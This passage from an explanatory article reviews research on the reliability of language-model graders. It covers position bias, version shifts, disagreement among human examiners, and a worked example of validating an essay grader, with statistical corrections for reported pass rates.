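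Some changes between grader versions can't be corrected by adding points to the old scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used machine-learning research proposals to test the common assumption that newer graders are harsher. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and the shift was even enough that a correction can mostly remove it from the average. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and the two versions ranked the proposals differently. Converting the old scores can't reproduce the new ranking, so the proposals need to be graded again.

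Mistral-Small 3.2 failed in a different way, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Repeating the grading would not expose this, because the repeated scores would almost always match. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. The problem was in turning that assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt made the scores somewhat more varied, and the problem did not occur when the model graded code reviews. An anchor set needs both weak and strong work to catch such a failure.

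### A stable preference for one position

In pairwise grading, a model can be consistent because it keeps favoring the same position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on three benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity* and measured both repeat agreement and position bias for most of them. To measure position bias, they presented every pair in both orders and calculated how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%.

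On MT-Bench, Qwen3 8B had a repeat agreement of 0.992 and a position bias of 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat agreement of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. Swapping the two answers changed Qwen's verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not reveal these errors, because Qwen nearly always gives the same verdict.

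A grader can also have high repeat agreement and little position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had a repeat agreement of 0.958 and a position bias of only 0.4 points. Repeat agreement and position bias therefore need separate tests, and the position bias test is easy to run because it needs no human marks. All these results come from runs at temperature 0, with extended reasoning turned off or limited where possible, so they may not apply to a model that reasons at length before grading.

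Norman and colleagues also report a large gap between raw agreement with people and Cohen's kappa. On MT-Bench, the best model by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. The gap ranged from 34 to 41 points across the 21 models, compared with an average of about 10 on RewardBench, where one answer is always better.

Correcting for chance cannot explain the whole gap on MT-Bench. The raw figure, like the original 85% figure for GPT-4, excludes ties, and without ties 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The published kappas are so much lower that they must include ties. Readers comparing two agreement figures should check how each treats ties and whether it corrects for chance.

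A grader that does well on one benchmark may also do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench, where people chose the answer they preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

### When the examiners disagree

All the error figures above treat a human mark as the right answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which qualified examiners disagreed about the right mark. Three examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. All the graders had the same question, official grading rules, model answer and candidate's answer.

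Three answers caused most of the disagreement. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but did not name Section 1023/1, the legal provision that decides the case. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion scores 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify how serious it is to omit the decisive provision.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
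|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The examiners agreed on what the candidate had written but disagreed about the rules. Examiner A thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, while B and C gave credit for an argument that covered the substance of the provision without naming it. The average human mark for the first answer is 5.3, and all three models in the table came within a point of it, although no examiner gave a mark close to it. Compared with the median of 7, the models look too harsh. Whether they are wrong depends on how the researcher combines the examiners' marks.

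Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as agreeing with B and C. This overstates the agreement, since many of these models gave marks between the two human positions. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the three answers a 5.5. A developer who chooses the model that agrees best with the panel will reject one that grades as A does, even though the rules allow A's interpretation.

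Agreement among models does not reveal this. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the three models in the table and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three contested answers, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern on a larger scale. On all seven of their sets with graded levels, Jev and three language models agreed more with one another than with the human marks. On essays by language learners, for example, their weighted kappa was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with people. Such a gap can come from noise in the human marks or from errors that the models share.

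Comparisons on contested answers also tend to favor models for a statistical reason. When a researcher selects answers because the examiners disagreed on them, low agreement among those examiners is guaranteed, but the model's scores played no part in the selection. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested this on ratings of short descriptions of computer code. They removed one person from the human panel, selected contested items using only the other raters, and treated the removed person as the model. On one criterion, this reproduced the apparent advantage GPT-4-turbo had shown over people. The bar exam's contested answers were selected in the same way, so the models' higher agreement on them doesn't show that they are better graders. The gap in the grading rules is stronger evidence, because anyone can check it without looking at the scores.

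Three examiners and 15 answers are too few to show how many Thai examiners would side with A. More gradings by a model would not settle the question either. The exam board has to decide how much to deduct for an omitted provision and add that to the rules.

When the criteria have to stay open to interpretation, human raters can record the disagreement in their marks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting raters select every rating they consider reasonable instead of only one. An examiner who could defend either a 1 or a 7 would record both, and a model that gave a 4 would match neither. In a test with five commercial models rating toxic comments, the usual comparison with a single combined label selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by the proposed method.

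## How to test a grader before relying on it

Suppose a university department wants a language model to mark one essay question for 1,200 first-year students, on a scale from 0 to 20 with a pass mark of 10. The model gives nearly the same mark every time, and its average matches the human average, but it often gets the pass or fail decision wrong. This example is invented, but real graders have shown the same faults.

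### Step 1: State the decision

Before seeing any results, the department writes down what the marks will decide, in this case who passes, and how many mistakes it can accept. It will use the grader alone only if the grader passes at most 5% of the answers that should fail and fails at most 5% of those that should pass.

Low-stakes ranking requires less testing. If the department only wanted to pick ten good essays for class discussion, the grader's severity wouldn't matter, and the main check would be the rank correlation with human marks. If it wanted to compare two teaching methods, the grader's scores would also have to differ from human marks by the same amount, on average, for both groups. For example, a grader that favors long essays would favor whichever method produces longer ones.

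### Step 2: Draw answers from the whole range

The department uses last year's marks to pick 200 answers to the same question from last year's exam. It takes 40 with marks from 0 to 4, 40 from 5 to 9, 60 from 10 to 14 and 60 from 15 to 20, so that both the extremes and the borderline are well represented. Picking by the grader's own marks would distort the error rates that the test is meant to measure.

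Most published sample sizes are for a different purpose, testing whether a grader can replace one human marker. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend 50 to 100 answers for this, though their stricter setting typically needed 100 to 150. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, simulated graders that were more accurate than the human markers. Their test recognized 88% of them with 100 answers and 98% with 200.

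For pass-or-fail decisions, the number of passing answers and the number of failing answers each matter. If a grader wrongly passed 4 of 80 failing answers, its measured error rate would be 5%, but its true rate could be as high as 12%. So 200 answers are enough to reject a bad grader but not to prove that a good one meets a 5% limit. For low-stakes ranking, 50 to 100 answers are a reasonable start.

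### Step 3: Have two people grade them

Two people mark all 200 answers independently, without seeing the grader's marks, and then agree on a mark wherever they differ. In the example, their first marks differ by 1.3 points on average, and they disagree about pass or fail on 14 answers (7%). By the agreed marks, 120 answers pass and 80 fail.

If the two people disagree often, the rubric probably needs work before anyone tests the grader, as in the Thai bar exam.

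### Step 4: Repeat the grading

The department runs the grader five times on every answer, in separate calls. It computes the standard deviation of the repeated marks and counts the answers whose pass-or-fail verdict changes. The standard deviation is 0.4 points, and 192 of the 200 answers get the same verdict every time. The grader passes this test easily. If it had failed, averaging several runs would have been the first thing to try.

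### Step 5: Reword the prompt and change the scale

Next, the department makes small changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. The department also tries a 0–100 scale and converts the marks back to the original scale.

Two ordinary runs differ on about 4 verdicts here, which is the baseline for judging the other changes. Rewording changes 6 verdicts, so the wording hardly matters. The new scale changes 21, so the department keeps the 0–20 scale that its rubric and human markers use. If rewording had changed many more verdicts than repetition did, the criteria would probably have needed clearer definitions.

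### Step 6: Plant known errors

The department takes 30 answers that people marked at 15 or more and inserts a mistake that loses 4 points under the rubric. It rewords another 30 without changing their content. A person checks all 60, since an edit can change more than intended.

The reworded answers keep their marks to within 0.1 points on average, as they should. The answers with planted mistakes should lose 4 points but lose only 1.5, so the grader either misses many of the mistakes or deducts too little for them. Its written reasons can show which. Like the olympiad proofs with inserted errors, these answers still look like good work, so the test also needs real weak answers.

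### Step 7: Compare the marks, especially at the pass mark

The department now compares one ordinary run with the agreed human marks.

| Human mark | Answers | Human average | Grader average | Wrong pass-or-fail decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 36 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | 44 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 24 |
| 10 to 14 | 62 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 15 to 20 | 58 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 36 |

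The overall averages match only because the grader is too generous to weak answers and too harsh on strong ones. The histograms show the same thing. People gave 36 answers a mark of 4 or less and 58 a mark of 15 or more, while the grader gave 15 and 32. (The department can use the two people's separate marks to rule out regression to the mean.)

At the pass mark, the grader wrongly passes 24 of the 80 failing answers (30%) and wrongly fails 12 of the 120 passing ones (10%), both far over the limit.

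Adding points to every mark can't fix this, because the grader's marks aren't too high or too low on average. Stretching the marks wouldn't fix it either, because those near 10 would barely move. Requiring a 12 from the grader instead of a 10 would cut the wrong passes from 24 to 8 but raise the wrong fails from 12 to 34. The grader might still be good enough for picking essays to discuss, since its marks have a correlation of about 0.8 with the human marks.

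### Step 8: Check whether confidence separates right from wrong

The grader's stated confidence is at least 95% in 150 of its 200 decisions. Of those 150 decisions, 23 are wrong, as are 13 of the other 50. The AUROC for using stated confidence to separate correct decisions from wrong ones is 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Re-marking the 50 less confident decisions would find only 13 of the 36 errors.

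Closeness to the pass mark is a better guide in this example. The 64 answers that the grader marked from 8 to 11 contain 26 of the errors. To meet both 5% limits, people would have to re-mark everything from 8 to 13, which is 107 of the 200 answers. The grader could therefore save the department slightly less than half of the marking.

### Step 9: Fix the version and schedule the next test

The department records the exact model version, prompt, scale and settings. It keeps 100 of the human-marked answers as an anchor set and runs the grader on them before every exam and after any change of version. If the average score on the anchor set has dropped by 0.7 points a year later, with a standard error of 0.2, the grader has probably changed. The department can then redo the table in step 7 without paying for new human marks. A new question or rubric needs new human marks, as does a prompt revised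 in response to these results.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

The department may also want to know what share of the 1,200 students deserve to pass. The grader passes 840 of them, or 70%. In the test, it classed 90% of the passing answers and 70% of the failing ones correctly. If the true pass rate is θ, the grader should pass 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones:

0.70 = 0.90 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)

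Solving for θ gives the general correction:

true rate = (observed rate + share of bad answers classed correctly − 1) / (share of good answers classed correctly + share of bad answers classed correctly − 1) = (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) ≈ 0.67

The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive it for language-model graders and add a confidence interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

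About 800 students therefore deserve to pass. The grader fails 80 of them and passes 120 who should fail. The reported pass rate is only 3 points too high, but 200 students get the wrong result, and the correction can't show which ones.

The uncertainty comes from both the class and the test answers:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × g(1 − g)/m₁] / (g + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate among n students, g and b are the shares of good and bad answers that the grader classed correctly, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the test. With n = 1,200, m₁ = 120 and m₀ = 80, the 95% interval runs from 57% to 76%. Lee and colleagues also make small-sample adjustments, which don't change these rounded limits.

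Human marks alone, for 200 randomly chosen students, would give a narrower interval than this, from about 60% to 73%. Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers does better than human marks alone only if it classes at least about 85% of each correctly, even when half the answers are good. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

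Lee and colleagues also say that about 200 human-graded answers can give an interval less than 10 points wide. In their example, a grader like this one passes 30% of answers, so the corrected rate is close to zero and the interval stops at zero. Their printed formula seems to require about 200 answers of each kind even in this example. In their Chatbot Arena tests, the average interval widths ranged from 18 to 27 points.

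A simpler correction subtracts the grader's average error on the test answers. In the example, the grader passed 66% of them and people passed 60%, so the class's 70% would become 64%. This is too low because the test contained a smaller share of good answers than the class did. The formula above allows for this difference, but it assumes that good and bad answers are each as easy to recognize in the class as in the test. If the test has relatively more borderline answers, its error rates are too high for the class, and the department should weight each band of marks by its share of the class.

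*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the grader can barely tell good answers from bad, because the denominator approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a grader that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in customer-facing AI agents reported no faults in one batch. Without human checks, a reported fault rate of 0% from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate.

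If a grader is good, a small set of human labels can be enough to correct its results on a much larger set. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made a similar point. On 164 human-labeled pairs, it correctly identified 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were the same for the larger set.

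### Does the overall score follow from the rubric?

The department's rubric has four criteria worth 5 points each, so the grader's total should equal the sum of its four sub-scores. If the total is often higher than the sum for weak answers, software should calculate the total from the sub-scores instead, and the department should repeat step 7 with the new totals.

Many rubrics don't fix how the criteria combine. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, handle this with a regression that predicts the overall score from the sub-scores:

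overall score = b₀ + b₁ × criterion 1 + … + b₅ × criterion 5 + error

One way to test a grader is to predict its overall scores from its scores on each criterion, using both a linear model and one that adds squares and products in case the criteria interact. The share of variance that the better model leaves unexplained measures how far the overall score departs from the rubric. On Arena-Hard, with five criteria such as correctness and style, that share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without.

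A low unexplained share isn't sufficient, because a strong halo effect would also let the sub-scores predict the total. Feuer and colleagues found signs of such an effect too, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. A tester should therefore check both the unexplained share and the correlations between criteria, though neither shows whether the scores are right.

### Item response theory

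Counting changed verdicts, as in step 5, mixes two things: how sensitive the grader is to wording, and how many answers happen to lie near the pass mark. Item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can pull them apart. Choi and colleagues treat each version of the prompt as a question and the quality of the answer as the ability:

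P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the answer's quality, which is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which describes how sharply its scores separate good answers from bad, and its own thresholds βₖ. Suppose α is 2 and the threshold for a score of at least 4 is 0.5. An answer of quality 1 then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a reworded prompt raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

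Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this model. Prompt consistency measures how much the range of quality within each score varies between versions of the prompt, and should be 0.10 or lower. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in the quality estimates that isn't estimation error, and should be at least 0.7. None of the seven language models they tested met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on the relevance of summaries (0.05 and 0.92) but neither on the naturalness of dialogue (0.28 and 0.57).

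The two failures need different fixes. When the wording mattered too much, more detailed criteria usually helped, lowering GPT-4o's sensitivity to wording on naturalness to 0.10. Asking for reasoning as well lowered it to 0.01 but made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five dialogue criteria. When reliability was low, lengthening the scale from three points to five raised it to at least 0.90 for every model on the three criteria tested, but seven points brought no consistent further gain.

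"Quality" in this model means quality as the grader judges it. The grader misses the same problems under every version of the prompt, so the department's grader could meet both standards and still pass 30% of the failing answers. A second stage of the method compares the quality estimates with estimates from human scores. On text, the models' estimates mostly rose with the human scores but were on a different scale, which rescaling may partly correct. On one image-editing task, the models' estimates sometimes fell as the human scores rose, so the models were probably judging something different from what the people were judging.

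### Bayesian models of graders

The UK AI Security Institute's method uses one statistical model to account for the possible causes of a score. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a researcher who scores 100 answers from 1 to 10 and has a grader score the same answers. The model predicts each score from who gave it and estimates how much higher or lower the grader scores than the researcher. It reports this difference with a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

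The offset is on a log-odds scale. If the researcher has a 50% chance of giving an answer at least a 6, an offset of −0.5 means the grader has a 38% chance. The researcher can decide in advance which offsets are too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest −0.18 to 0.18, which would change a 50% chance by at most 4.5 percentage points. If the offset's whole interval lies inside that range, the grader and the researcher are equivalent for practical purposes.

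Adding terms lets a tester answer more questions with the same data. One term can compare two models that wrote the answers, and another can test whether a grader favors answers from its own model family. With several markers, the method estimates one average for people and another for graders, and each person's marks also help to estimate the others. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the method also works for pass-or-fail verdicts and counts of mistakes.

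It can also explain a low agreement figure. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. After they removed each marker's average offset from the model, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in the markers' severity rather than noise. The examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence of how real graders behave.

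The result depends on which terms the tester includes in the model. With only a grader term, the estimated offset for the department's grader would be almost zero, because the grader scores weak answers too high and strong answers too low, and these errors cancel. The department would need a term that lets the offset vary with the quality of the answer, and it could use last year's marks to measure that quality.

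### Can the grader replace a randomly chosen person?

Calderon and colleagues' test needs at least three human markers, so the department would have to add one. The software leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each answer, whether the grader's mark or that person's mark is closer to the other people's marks. A tie counts for both. Because people cost more than the grader, the test then allows the grader a margin of 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against trained markers and 0.2 against experts.

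Suppose the grader does at least as well as one trained marker on 70% of answers, and that marker does at least as well as the grader on 78%. The grader counts as beating this marker if 70% is significantly above 63%, which is 78% minus a 15-point allowance. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the markers. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some form of prompt.

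This version works best when the same few people mark many answers, but Omar and colleagues' version also works when different people mark different answers. Their version repeatedly draws a random set of answers with three human labels each, swaps one label for the grader's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth, so if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed labels must stay above 0.56, with allowance for chance.

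Graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard reasoning prompt, and in 95 when each model used the prompt that worked best. On one image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is less useful when people barely agree, because random labels can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when agreement is at least 0.2.

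A study of German law exams shows how much the result of testing a grader can depend on the material. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers marked 45 case solutions on a 100-point scale, with three blind reviews for each solution. Law students and others had written 15 without AI and 15 with its help, and language models had written the other 15. The main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, had almost no offset on average (0.01 points), but its mark for a single solution was typically off by 10.8 points. Its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' marks, and its agreement with them on pass or fail had a kappa of 0.60. The reviewers also disagreed widely with each other, and the highest and lowest marks for a solution were 24 points apart on average.

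On the 30 solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers and so passed with a winning rate of 0.60. Four other graders failed, with rates of 0.40 or lower. When Nagl and colleagues used the exam author's mark as the standard, GPT-5.4-mini again had a winning rate of 0.60 on these solutions, but its rate was 0.00 on solutions written by language models. A grader that passes on student work may therefore be unsuitable for comparing AI models.

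The samples were too small to settle either result. Each reviewer had marked 7 to 21 of the solutions used in a test, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 ran from 0.15 to 0.95. A grader counts as beating a reviewer only if the difference is statistically significant, so the small number of AI-written solutions may also have contributed to the winning rate of 0.00. With five reviewers and three reviews per solution, a test would need about 85 to 165 solutions of each kind to give each reviewer the recommended 50 to 100 answers.
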